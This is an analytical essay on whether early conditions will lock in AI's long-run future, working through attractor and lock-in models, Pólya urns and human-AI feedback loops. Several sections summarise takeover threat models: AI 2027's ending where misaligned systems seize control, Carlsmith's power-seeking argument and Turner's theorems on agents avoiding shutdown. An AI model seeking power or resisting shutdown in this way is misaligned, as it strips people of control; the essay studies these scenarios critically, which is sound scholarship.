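# Testing claims that early conditions will fix AI's long-run future

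## The rival stories and what would separate them

Researchers disagree about how much the coming years will determine the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI). According to several influential accounts, some early condition will decide the outcome for an extremely long time, and people will find the result nearly impossible to undo. In one version, the outcome depends on which country or company leads when machines first reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to match people at nearly all intellectual work. In others, it depends on the values that developers give those machines, or on when AI systems begin to do AI research themselves. Other researchers expect AI to spread over decades, much as electricity did, with no such turning point, and some philosophers suspect that early differences of almost every kind fade with time.

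Once it is clear what each account claims and where they disagree, models, experiments, history and current measurements can help test them, even though nobody can run the future twice. Much of the vocabulary comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time, and a marble on a tray is enough to explain it.

### A marble on a tray

A marble dropped on a tray with two hollows and a low ridge between them rolls to the bottom of one hollow. If someone taps the tray, the marble rolls back there. The bottom of each hollow is an *attractor*, a state that a system moves towards and returns to after small disturbances. All the points from which the marble ends up in the left hollow make up that attractor's *basin of attraction*. The ridge is the boundary between the two basins.

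An outcome shows *path dependence* if a different start could have led to a different outcome. For example, a marble dropped on a ridge comes to rest on one side or the other depending on where it lands. *Persistence* is a weaker property, which means only that a feature lasts a long time. A marble at the bottom of a round bowl will stay there all day, but this isn't evidence of path dependence, because it would have ended up there from any starting point.

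*Lock-in* is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. Suppose someone shakes the tray so hard that the marble keeps hopping over the ridge, then gradually shakes it less. Early on, nobody can predict where the marble will finish. Once the shaking is too weak to lift it over the ridge, only one resting place is likely. The marble does nothing unusual at that moment, which creates a problem discussed later.

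Early differences hardly matter inside a wide basin, but near a boundary they can change the final outcome. Suppose the tray is 30 cm wide, with the ridge 20 cm from the left edge. Marbles that land at 5 cm and 12 cm finish in the same place, but marbles that land at 19.9 cm and 20.1 cm do not. If a marble lands at random and a draught then pushes it 1 cm to the right, the push changes where it finishes only if the marble landed in the last centimetre before the ridge, which happens one time in thirty.

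Writing about AI often blurs the two stories by concluding that present choices about some future are momentous because that future is a powerful attractor. Taken alone, a powerful attractor is a reason to think those choices matter less. If competition will push every society to hand its affairs to machines whatever anyone does now, present choices mostly affect when that happens. They are momentous only if the world is close to a boundary between that future and a different one, which needs separate evidence.

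Basins can also change size. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who can either practise a task or delegate it to an AI assistant. Skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, and the person delegates more when assisted work seems to go better. Small differences in starting skill or reliance can lead to different long-run outcomes, and a more capable assistant can enlarge the basin of the low-skill outcome. Someone who would end up highly skilled with a mediocre assistant may therefore end up with low skill with a better one, even if they start with the same habits. This result is mathematical and doesn't show whether real people behave as the model assumes.

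### Values that machines preserve

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) is the most careful statement of the case for durable early influence, and it concerns what would be technically possible. It argues that many features of society could become stable for millions or even trillions of years, and that they could take many different forms, so early events would select the form. It contrasts this with two other views of the next million years. On the first, the future has one likely outcome, which present events do little to change: humanity almost certainly dies out, Darwinian pressure turns all intelligent life into efficient reproducers, or moral reflection leads everyone to the same higher goal. On the second, the choices of intelligent beings stay unpredictable forever, so society never settles into a stable form.

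No human institution has lasted anything like that long, so the argument depends on what AI would change. A digital record can exist in many copies, and the chance that random damage alters most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Redundancy also protects computation, with modest overhead. An AGI, or a detailed emulation of a human brain, could therefore carry a complex set of values forward without loss. Unlike a written constitution, it could also answer questions about cases its makers never imagined.

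Preserving values is useless if the machines that act on them drift. An AGI must keep learning, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could start an untouched copy of the original system for each hard decision, let many copies with different experience vote, or reset its working systems often. The last part of the mechanism is defence against enemies, which would rest on undisputed military and economic dominance. An institution with that dominance could spread its copies over the planet, deploy far more loyal machines than any opponent, and watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival. Past regimes fell to invasion, the deaths of their leaders, new technology and revolt, and by this account each of these could stop being a threat.

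The authors consider their arguments about storage and enemies solid, but they are less certain about stable motives because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They also concede that serious philosophical reflection might lead all institutions to similar conduct from very different starting points. In that case, only institutions that refuse to reflect could preserve a wide variety of values. Throughout, they argue that an institution with stable values is feasible, and they discuss only briefly how likely anyone is to build one.

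In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill goes further and argues that durable early influence is reasonably likely within our lifetimes. He answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves wildly but still settles in one slot. He also adds several mechanisms to those above. Rulers might no longer die, and most new minds would be designed, so a regime could create citizens who sincerely approve of it. People might fix their own beliefs so that evidence could no longer change them. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the first division of them could last indefinitely.

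MacAskill also argues that leaders don't need permanent control at the outset to end up with it. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who can hold power for 10 years may use that time to secure 20 more, and those 20 to secure 40. Whether this works depends on how often a step fails. With a start of 10 years and a doubling each time, it takes 17 steps to cover a million years. If each step has a one in ten chance of failing, the chance of completing them all is about 17%; if it is one in a hundred, about 84%. MacAskill offers no failure rate. He cites a long list of rulers who purged their opponents, from Innocent III to Pol Pot, but those cases are much better evidence that people want to entrench themselves than that they can stay entrenched.

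His headline estimate is that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a fall of a third reduces the standard deviation by about 18%. That is a large effect for one century to have on all later ones, but it leaves most of the range open and is much weaker than the slogan that this century decides everything. He presents the estimate as his own judgement.

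### Takeover after machines automate AI research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a different story, centered on the speed of AI progress. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors trail it by three to nine months. AI systems take over more and more of the company's research, so progress accelerates. The size of the acceleration depends on the returns to research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company presses on and loses control to systems whose goals differ from those of their makers. In the "slowdown" ending, it pulls back in time. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Because the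 scenario gives dates for its events, readers can check it against what happens as the years pass.

Both endings start from roughly the same premises, so the story describes a boundary, with two nearly identical worlds finishing far apart. The fork is a choice made in the writing, though, rather than a finding. The race ending was completed first, and the other was added to show a more hopeful course as well. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the writing, but they cannot show how close the real world is to such a boundary.

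Arguments that powerful machines would take over usually rest on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so machines with very different goals would all seek it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines this step in an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be feasible to build powerful AI agents, that people will have strong incentives to do so, and that well-aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive. He also holds that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans, that this will grow until humanity is disempowered, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

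Thorstad objects that the usual defences prove too little. The claim that an agent will pursue power is stronger than the claim that power would help it reach its goals, because agents care about several things at once. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money but does not rob banks to get it. The argument needs the still stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

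Some researchers have tried to close the gap with theorems, the best known by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can either switch itself off or enter a region with many possible states. If the rewards were shuffled at random among all the states, the highest reward would usually land on a state other than "off", so staying on is better for "most" reward functions. Thorstad answers that training does not shuffle rewards. Someone who slightly likes helping an old woman across the road and greatly dislikes robbing her could not easily have ended up with those two values swapped, however many shufflings are mathematically possible. He also argues that if the off switch were replaced with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, the same reasoning would imply that most agents will choose to count sheep.

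This is a good objection to the counting argument. Thorstad is less convincing when he asks the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research and reports its principled refusal. The refusal is some evidence of the chatbot's moral understanding, but much weaker evidence of how a far more capable agent would act when working alone for months. In any case, the criticism concerns whether a takeover would happen. A reader could accept all of it and still think that a takeover would last if it did happen.

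### Influence that drains away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose influence without a sudden leap in AI ability or a plot by the machines. On its account, economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well in large part because they need people. US consumer spending is about 70% of national output, and the share of output that pays for labour stayed near 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. If that need disappeared, people would still vote and shop, but their choices would matter less and less. The paper compares this to "rentier" states, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they live on oil revenue.

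The parts then reinforce one another. Firms that profit from replacing people use the money to influence law and opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Those who resist the pressure to automate lose out to those who don't. Remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports everyone out of taxes on AI profits, citizens rely on a state that no longer needs them. On this account, the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible.

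Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in this account (and in a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh) runs only one way. Societies also react. People form movements, governments reverse course, and fear of a technology can change its path before it arrives. Jedlička therefore expects trajectories that branch, reverse or jump. The objection has force, but it overstates how far the accounts leave out opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that competition and growing economic power would wear down the resistance. The dispute depends on how strong the resistance is compared with the pressure, which neither side estimates. Jedlička also does not reject path dependence, which is on his own list of social mechanisms. A successful counter-movement might simply move the world into another basin of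 attraction.

Gradual disempowerment looks like an outcome that many different starting conditions would lead to. Which company leads or which country wins matters little, because the same incentives act on all of them. This is hard to reconcile with stories in which the leader's identity decides everything, yet people who worry about AI often hold both views.

### The order of arrival

Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, uses the language of attractors most openly. In his account, the early condition is whether centralised AGI arrives before or after decentralised collective intelligence, in which many separate minds solve problems together with no central controller. The world settles into competition and monopoly if centralised AGI comes first, and into cooperation if collective intelligence does. Past a threshold, he argues,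 the system shows *hysteresis*, meaning that undoing the cause does not undo the effect, and only a large outside push could move the system back.

Williams supports this with equations, one of which deserves a closer look. Let x be the share of agents that cooperate, C the payoff to cooperation and D the payoff to its opposite. The share then changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(C − D).

If C and D are fixed numbers, the equation contradicts the thesis. From any mixed start, cooperation spreads to everyone if C is larger and dies out if D is larger, so there is only one basin and the order of arrival doesn't matter. Two basins appear only if the payoffs depend on how many agents already cooperate. For instance, if C − D = x − 0.5, where x is the share of agents cooperating, cooperation dies out from a start at 49% and spreads to everyone from a start at 51%. Williams says that early dominance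 raises the payoff from competing, but he neither gives a formula for this effect nor measures it, and the claim of irreversibility depends entirely on it. He proposes to test the theory with simulations, historical cases and data on research networks, but reports no results.

### No turning point, or none that lasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the common premise of these stories. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. New methods, the products that use them, and people's adoption of those products move at different speeds, and the slower stages govern the effect on society, so they expect transformation to take decades. Control stays mainly with people and organisations, and more and more human work consists of exercising it. They reject "fast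 takeoff", and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal. (The two camps have since found enough common ground to write a joint essay.)

They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and about what comes after it they write, "We do not know." They deny only that there will be a deciding moment in the foreseeable future. They leave open whether several stable long-run outcomes exist and whether a later generation might have to choose among them.

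Philosophers have a more general reason for doubt, which is that early effects "wash out". Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, states this idea precisely and calls it Weak Attractors. The thesis concerns how much a choice between two options today changes the probability that the world will be in some valuable state, such as having just political institutions, at a given future time. The difference may be large after 100 years, but according to the thesis it shrinks so fast that almost nothing is left after a million. Tarsney evaluates the thesis and reaches mixed conclusions. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper reports that he calls the events that threaten a lasting difference "exogenous nullifying events".

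Suppose a decision raises the chance of a good state by 10 percentage points, and each year brings a 1-in-1,000 chance of an event that erases the difference. After 1,000 years 3.7 points remain, and after 10,000 years less than a thousandth of a point. If the yearly risk instead halves every thousand years, the difference levels off at about 2.4 points. Much of the disagreement between MacAskill and the sceptics is about whether the events that upset human plans will keep coming at a steady rate, as in the first calculation, or die away, as in the second.

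The two probabilities can also be equal for opposite reasons. The world may have one stable outcome that every path leads to. Or it may have no stable outcomes, so that a small choice changes everything later on in ways nobody can foresee, which also leaves the probabilities equal. Someone who wants to influence the far future fails in both cases, even though the future is easy to predict in the first case and impossible in the second.

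Sceptics often make an exception for extinction, which does seem to last. MacAskill argues that this exception conflicts with their scepticism. He puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth above 50%, and the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who lives here. Calling that an improvement requires believing that an event this century can predictably affect the quality of civilisation over vast stretches of time, which sceptics deny.

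### Five claims in one story

A fully specified attractor story consists of five claims: there are several stable outcomes, a named early condition selects among them, the result resists reversal, it lasts a very long time, and the deciding period falls at a stated time. The accounts differ in which of these claims they include.

| Account | Several stable outcomes? | What selects among them? | Hard to reverse? | Lasts very long? | When? |
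|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | Yes, as a possibility | The values a dominant institution adopts | Feasibly | Millions of years, perhaps trillions | After AGI, perhaps with no sharp moment |
| MacAskill | Yes | Who holds power, and with what values | Yes, largely because the powerful will not want change | For a good part of civilisation's life | Fairly likely this century |
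| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Two endings | Whether the leading company slows down | Yes, after a takeover | Not the scenario's subject | Within years |
| Kulveit and colleagues | One main destination | No special condition; falling need for people drives it | Effectively yes | Permanent | No date, no single moment |
| Williams | Two | Which kind of intelligence comes first | Yes, past a threshold | Yes | At an undated threshold |
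| Narayanan and Kapoor | No position | AI alone does not; institutions shape its course | People keep control | No position | Deny a sudden turning point |
| Weak Attractors, in Tarsney's statement | Perhaps for a while | Nothing, over the very long run | No | No | Never |

Each claim needs its own evidence. A dynasty's five-century rule supports the claim that political arrangements can last, but it doesn't show whether a different founder would have produced a different country. When identical starts lead to different endings in an experiment, the result supports the claim that several outcomes are possible. Whether any of them would survive a serious attempt at reversal remains untested. Because the probabilities multiply, someone who gives each of the five claims an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole story about 33%.

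### Why nobody can watch lock-in happen

Lock-in is hard to test for directly because it is defined in terms of uncertainty about the future. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say a feature of the future locks in when there is notable uncertainty about it before some time and much less afterwards. To keep this from depending on anyone's private hunches, they imagine a "hyper-informed observer" who has seen the histories of millions of civilisations like ours and knows how such situations usually turn out. Real observers have seen only part of one history. They can record that a government has survived, but to know that it will last, they would have to know how large a shock it could withstand and how large future shocks will be.

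Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes lock-in as a point at which key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. This rival definition looks easier to apply than the one based on uncertainty, but it leaves out cases that MacAskill regards as central. For example, a ruler who designed himself and his successors to love a law will never abolish it, although he still could. The definition based on uncertainty covers such cases. Its acknowledged weakness is that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled view of people who have thought for a long time and remain willing to think again.

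Lock-in in this sense does not require anything to stay the same. MacAskill gives the example of a contest between the United States and China for global dominance after superintelligence. The winner's form of government might later change beyond recognition, yet the contest could still have altered the long-run future. An observer who waited for things to stop changing would miss this. An observer also could not check the estimate that variance falls by a third, because variance describes a spread of possible futures and only one of them will occur.

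### How far an observation should move anyone

The remaining task is to find things people can observe and compare how strongly each account predicts them. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if one account is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the prior odds of the first account against its rival by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose a reader thinks two stories equally likely, then sees an observation that had a probability of 0.80 under the first story and 0.75 under the second. The ratio of those probabilities is about 1.07, so the reader's belief in the first story rises only from 50% to 52%. The observation is almost worthless as a test because it fits both stories nearly equally well, although a supporter of the first could truthfully say that events had borne it out. An observation with a probability of 0.6 under the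 first story and 0.1 under the second has a ratio of 6 and would raise belief from 50% to 86%, even though it was far from certain under the first story. It would take about 28 independent observations of the weaker kind to raise belief as much.

The reader's initial probability also matters. A reader who gave the first story a 10% chance would move to 40% on seeing the stronger evidence, so two reasonable people can accept the same ratio and still disagree. When the ratio is exactly 1 for everything one could observe in some setting, the two stories are *observationally equivalent* there, and no amount of data from that setting will help decide between them.

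Over short periods, the AI stories are hard to tell apart. Escape velocity makes it likely, for example, that a government will use AI to stay in power ten years longer than anyone expected. So does the view that effects wash out over millennia, because ten years is very short on that scale. A small lead in AI research that grew within months into a lasting military advantage would separate the stories better. MacAskill expects something like this from an explosion in AI capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect adoption to happen in slow stages, should find it surprising.

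A ratio requires a probability from each side, but few writers provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like normal technology, but they attach no probabilities. The claim in *AGI and Lock-in* is even harder to score. If ultra-stable institutions are merely feasible, it would not be surprising if nobody built one over a century, and only slightly surprising if somebody tried and failed in that time.

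## Mathematical models of futures with several stable outcomes

A mathematical model, unlike history, can be rerun from any number of starting points. A few small models are enough to define terms such as basin and hysteresis exactly, and to show which observations could support the claim that early conditions decide an outcome.

### Two stable states in one equation

The marble on the tray has a standard mathematical counterpart. Let x describe the state of some system, and let h be a steady outside pressure on it. The state changes at the rate

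dx/dt = x − x³ + h.

For example, let x = +1 mean that people make nearly all the important decisions in an economy, and x = −1 that machines do. Then h is the net push from laws and markets, positive towards people and negative towards machines. Nobody has fitted the equation to an economy, so this is only an illustration.

With no outside pressure (h = 0), the system is at rest where x − x³ = 0, at x = −1, 0 and +1. From x = 0.1 the rate of change is 0.099, so x rises toward +1. From x = 1.2 the rate is −0.528, so x falls back toward +1. From a start just below 0, x falls toward −1. The two attractors are −1 and +1, and 0 is the boundary between their basins.

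If x starts at +1 and h falls slowly, the upper state falls from 1 while the boundary rises from 0, and they meet at about 0.577 when h reaches about −0.385. Past that point the upper state no longer exists, and x drops to about −1.15. If h then returns to zero, x stays near −1 because the lower state still exists at h = 0. Returning x to the upper state requires pushing h above +0.385. This gap of 0.77 between the pressure that causes the change and the pressure that undoes it is called hysteresis. Reversal is possible throughout, but it takes much more effort than prevention would have.

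The same equation explains why a system may recover more slowly as it nears the edge. Suppose x is at rest at a stable value x*, and something nudges it by a small amount u. Putting x* + u into the equation, the terms without u cancel, because x* is a resting point, and the terms in u² and u³ are too small to matter. What remains is

du/dt = −(3x*² − 1)u,

so the nudge fades at the rate 3x*² − 1. At x* = 1 the rate is 2. At x* = 0.577, where the state disappears, it is zero. This is *critical slowing down*.

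| Pressure h | Upper state x* | Recovery rate | Time for a nudge to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| −0.19 | 0.89 | 1.36 | 0.51 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 3.6 |

Most of the slowing happens near the threshold, and halfway there the recovery rate has fallen by only about a third. Ecologists and climate scientists look for slowing recovery as a warning signal. They usually look in small natural fluctuations, because a system that recovers slowly resembles its recent past more closely. In the equation, the correlation between readings one time unit apart rises from about 0.14 at h = 0 to about 0.83 at h = −0.38.

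### How long a stable state lasts

Real systems also suffer random disturbances. Let s measure their size: with no other forces acting, the disturbances would typically carry x a distance of about s in one time unit. Any amount of such noise will eventually push x over the boundary, so neither state is permanent. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the standard formula for the average time before a system crosses from one stable state to the other. With h = 0 it gives

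T ≈ (2π/√2) × exp(0.5/s²).

The exponent is the height of the ridge between the two valleys (1/4 in this equation's units) divided by the strength of the noise, s²/2. The √2 comes from how sharply the landscape curves at the valley floor and the top of the ridge.

With disturbances of size s = 0.4, the expected stay is about 100 time units. It rises to about 13,000 at s = 0.25 and about 1.2 million at s = 0.2, though the valleys and the ridge are identical in all three cases. (The formula holds for weak disturbances, so the figure for s = 0.4 is the roughest.) Halving s from 0.4 to 0.2 makes the state last roughly 12,000 times longer, so whether a state can be called "irreversible" depends on the disturbances at least as much as on the state.

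This bears on the dispute between MacAskill and the sceptics. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an institution that suppresses revolt, invasion and rival technology. If societies behaved like this equation, such an institution could extend its life enormously by moderately reducing the size of shocks, without eliminating them. Someone who thought the size of the shocks was 0.25 when it was really 0.4 would also overestimate the institution's lifetime more than a hundredfold.

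This model also gives a simple version of MacAskill's "escape velocity". A regime that faces disturbances of 0.4 has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 time units. If it reduces the disturbances to 0.25 in that time, its expected remaining lifetime is 13,000 time units.

The fact that a system has stayed put is poor evidence about which situation it is in. Berglund reports that waiting times under weak noise follow an exponential distribution, so a system that has stayed put for a long time is no more or less likely to jump than before. Over 10 time units, the chance of seeing no jump is about 91% at s = 0.4 and 99.9% at s = 0.25. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.1. It rises to about 2.7 after 100 units and reaches 19 only after 300. An observer has to watch for roughly three times the shorter expected stay before the absence of a jump provides much evidence.

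Someone who knew the equation could calculate the expected stay from a fairly short record, without waiting for a jump. The state varies around +1 with a standard deviation of about 0.2 in the noisier case and 0.125 in the quieter one, so the record would show which case applies. For a society, though, nobody knows the height of the ridge, and the disturbances that matter most may be rare wars or inventions that don't appear in a record of a calm period.

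Noise also limits the value of critical slowing down as a warning. At h = 0 and s = 0.4 the system jumps about once every hundred time units, but its recovery rate at rest remains 2, so no slowing precedes the jump. When pressure and noise act together, the jump tends to come early. At h = −0.30 the ridge that keeps the system in the upper state is about a tenth of its original height, and disturbances of 0.25 would soon carry the system over it, well before h reached the threshold.

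### An urn and a coin with the same history

The two states in that equation exist from the start, whereas in the *Pólya urn* chance events create the long-run outcome. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour, so an early run of one colour makes that colour more likely to be drawn later. In the long run the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

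Take the sequence red, red, blue. The first red has probability 1/2, the second 2/3, and the blue 1/4, which multiply to 1/12. For blue, red, red the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4, which also multiply to 1/12. The same thing happens in general. Over n draws the number of balls in the urn runs from 2 to n + 1, so the denominators multiply to (n + 1)!. The k red draws contribute the numerators 1, 2, …, k, and the blue draws contribute 1, 2, …, n − k, whatever order they come in. Any particular sequence with k reds therefore has probability

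k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!.

The urn can be replaced with a coin that lands red or blue. The coin's bias, its probability of landing red, is chosen at random before the first toss, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and never changes. The bias can be represented by a marker dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each toss drops another random point on the line, which counts as red if it lands to the left of the marker. After n tosses there are n + 1 points, including the marker, and all (n + 1)! left-to-right orders are equally likely. A given sequence with k reds requires k particular points to the left of the marker and the other n − k to the right, which happens in k!(n − k)! of those orders. Its probability is therefore k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, the same as for the urn.

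We cannot distinguish the urn from the coin using a record of draws, however long, because the likelihood ratio is always 1. But early results play opposite roles in the two models. The urn's first few draws produced the long-run share and could easily have produced another, whereas the coin's long-run share was fixed before the first toss and the early results were only evidence of it. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) applies the urn's formula in the second way, to repeated outcomes that share a hidden environment.

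Statisticians have struggled with versions of this problem since at least 1920, under the name "true and apparent contagion". Workers who have had one accident may be more likely to have another because the first one shook them, or because they were accident-prone all along. The same ambiguity applies to a company that has led AI research for years. Its early successes may have brought in the money and staff that produced the later ones, or it may have been the strongest company from the beginning.

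The urn and the coin match exactly only because the order of the draws doesn't matter, which *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* attributes to "a stroke of luck". Under many other rules for adding balls, the order would carry some information. An observer could use that information only if they already knew which rules were plausible, and people who study history rarely do.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, objects to using the urn as the textbook example because its future depends on how many reds have come up and not on when, whereas historians usually care a great deal about sequence. The urn still shows path dependence in the sense that matters for claims about AI, since different early draws would have led to a different long-run share. But Page also distinguishes processes whose next outcome depends on the past from those whose long-run outcome does, a difference that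 claims about AI often miss. If someone adds a ball of the *opposite* colour after each draw, every draw affects the next one, but the share of red approaches one half regardless. Page's historical example is the American West, where the gold strike near Sutter's Mill affected which regions filled up first, though people would probably have moved from Ohio to California without it. Similarly, evidence that today's leading AI company got ahead by luck would not show whether it matters in the long run which company did.

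An intervention can distinguish the urn from the coin. Suppose a sealed machine displays an urn, and an observer doesn't know whether the machine draws from the urn or tosses a hidden coin and adds balls for show. After 7 reds in 10 draws, the urn holds 8 red balls and 4 blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. The chance is also 2/3 if the machine tosses a coin, given the evidence from those draws about the coin's bias. The observer then pours in 12 blue balls. This lowers the chance of red to 8/24, or 1/3, if the machine draws from the urn, but leaves it at 2/3 if the machine tosses a coin. If the next ten draws give 3 reds and 7 blues, the likelihood ratio in favour of the urn is about 5.4, which would raise a 50% belief in the urn to about 84%.

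The probabilities alone don't determine the effect of pouring in balls, so this test also requires knowing or assuming how the mechanism responds to interference. *Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines interventions for data of this sort, assuming that hidden, stable causes produce it. Under its definition, forcing one observation to take a chosen value leaves those causes unchanged, as with the coin.

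The effect of adding balls depends heavily on when the observer adds them. If the observer waits until 700 of 1,000 draws have been red, the same 12 blue balls lower the chance of red by less than one percentage point. The urn is easy to influence early on and gradually becomes very hard to influence, with no single moment at which it locks. This makes late tests less informative. If an intervention has no effect, the outcome may have been predetermined, or the intervention may have come too late and been too small.

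### Losing a skill to an AI assistant

In the model by Huang and Vishnoi, a person can practise a task or hand it to an AI assistant. Let θ be the person's skill, from 0 to 1, and p the share of tasks they delegate. The AI has a fixed skill θₐ. The error on a task is the squared distance from perfect skill, so it is (1 − θ)² for the person and (1 − θₐ)² for the AI. Skill and delegation then change together:

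dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here Δ sets how fast delegation wears skill away, and κ how quickly the person shifts towards whichever of the two makes smaller errors.

If the person always delegated the same share of tasks, p, skill would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) from any starting point above zero. With Δ = 2 and a third of tasks delegated, both a novice and an expert would end up at 0.5. There is only one attractor, so habits of delegation can do harm without creating path dependence. When delegation responds to results, two attractors appear, one at full skill with no delegation and the other at no skill with full delegation. Williams's equation for cooperation needed this kind of feedback from results but lacked it.

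The boundary between the two basins passes through the point where the person's skill equals the AI's and the delegated share is (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ). With Δ = 2 and an AI of skill 0.5, that share is one third. Someone with skill 0.5 who delegates 20% of their tasks is below the boundary and eventually becomes highly skilled. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead, the boundary passes through skill 0.8 at a share of 11%. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary share never falls as skill rises, so at skill 0.5 it is at most 11%. The same person, still delegating 20%, is now above the boundary and will lose the skill.

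In the model, anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will, from some point on, do worse than if they had never had it, but until then they may well do better. In simulations, a more capable AI can lengthen this period of apparent gains. An employer who measured output for six months could therefore find a real improvement whichever outcome the workers were heading for.

Small changes in habit don't move a person out of the low-skill state, but taking the AI away does. Skill then recovers from any level above zero, because the person has to practise again. The low-skill state also depends on the assumption that people learn nothing from work they delegate. When Huang and Vishnoi let users learn from the AI's output, the skill level in that state rises. If learning from the AI is as strong as forgetting, and the AI has skill 0.8, the person ends up at 0.4. If the quality of the AI's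 work depended entirely on the user's own skill, the pressure to delegate would vanish, and so would the mechanism that produces the low-skill state.

The model still has two basins after several such changes, including adding random noise to how people judge the AI. That is a reason to think the result doesn't depend on one convenient formula. But the paper's only dataset, which has four periods of 50 tasks, was made up to illustrate how to estimate the parameters.

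The paper predicts that learners on opposite sides of the estimated boundary should diverge, that small changes in early reliance should matter most for learners near the boundary, and that better AI should lower the boundary. According to the paper, the mechanism would be in doubt if learners' estimated side of the boundary had no relation to their later unaided performance. Testing this properly would require giving people randomly chosen tasks to do without AI, because the tasks people choose to do themselves are unlikely to be typical.

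### Beliefs that circulate between people and an AI

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop between language models and a whole population. The models learn from what people write, people take advice from the models, and the models then learn from what those people write. The worry is that this loop could make a group certain of something false. In the paper, "lock-in" means the entrenched belief itself, which is a narrower meaning than a fall in the number of likely futures.

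The formal model has one AI and N − 1 people, all estimating the same unknown number. Everyone receives a new, noisy measurement at each step. The AI also adopts each person's belief with weight λ₁, and each person adopts the AI's belief with weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. People don't talk to each other. They treat the AI as an independent source, although its belief is partly based on their own.

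The threshold is easiest to see by following one unit of confidence around the loop. The AI picks it up with weight λ₁, and N − 1 people each take it back with weight λ₂. After one round trip it has become

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units. If this number is below 1, the echo fades and the steady arrival of new measurements brings everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a constant pace. New measurements soon count for almost nothing, and errors in the earliest ones fix the final belief. In 15 simulated runs at 0.9, the group converged on the truth. At 1.0 it still tended that way but was overconfident, and at 1.1 all 15 runs ended on a false value.

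The group's final belief is path-dependent, but it can settle anywhere in a continuous range rather than at one of several separate stable outcomes. This doesn't imply a large error. In a group of 101, the average of even the first round of measurements is much closer to the truth than one person's guess, as long as the errors are independent. A serious mistake requires a shared initial bias, which averaging can't remove.

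Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, since with 101 members it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1. But how weak it is depends on how trust changes with group size. If the AI gives the combined opinion of all its users the same total weight however many there are, so that λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), the threshold becomes λ₂ = 1, and people would have to trust the AI more than themselves to cross it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to scale down their trust as groups grow. Whether real systems cross the threshold depends on this scaling, but they don't estimate either weight from data.

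In one set of simulations, a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, simulated 100 people with opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, along with an authority that summarised the group's views and that everyone consulted. On all four topics, opinions that began widely spread ended close together near one extreme. In one case, the average opinion moved from near 0.5 to around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 over 200 rounds. This is good evidence that consulting an authority that summarises the group's views can make copies of that model converge. It is weaker evidence of path dependence, because a leaning in the model could also drive every run to the same place. To show path dependence, runs with the same topic and the same opening opinions would have to end sometimes at one extreme and sometimes at the other.

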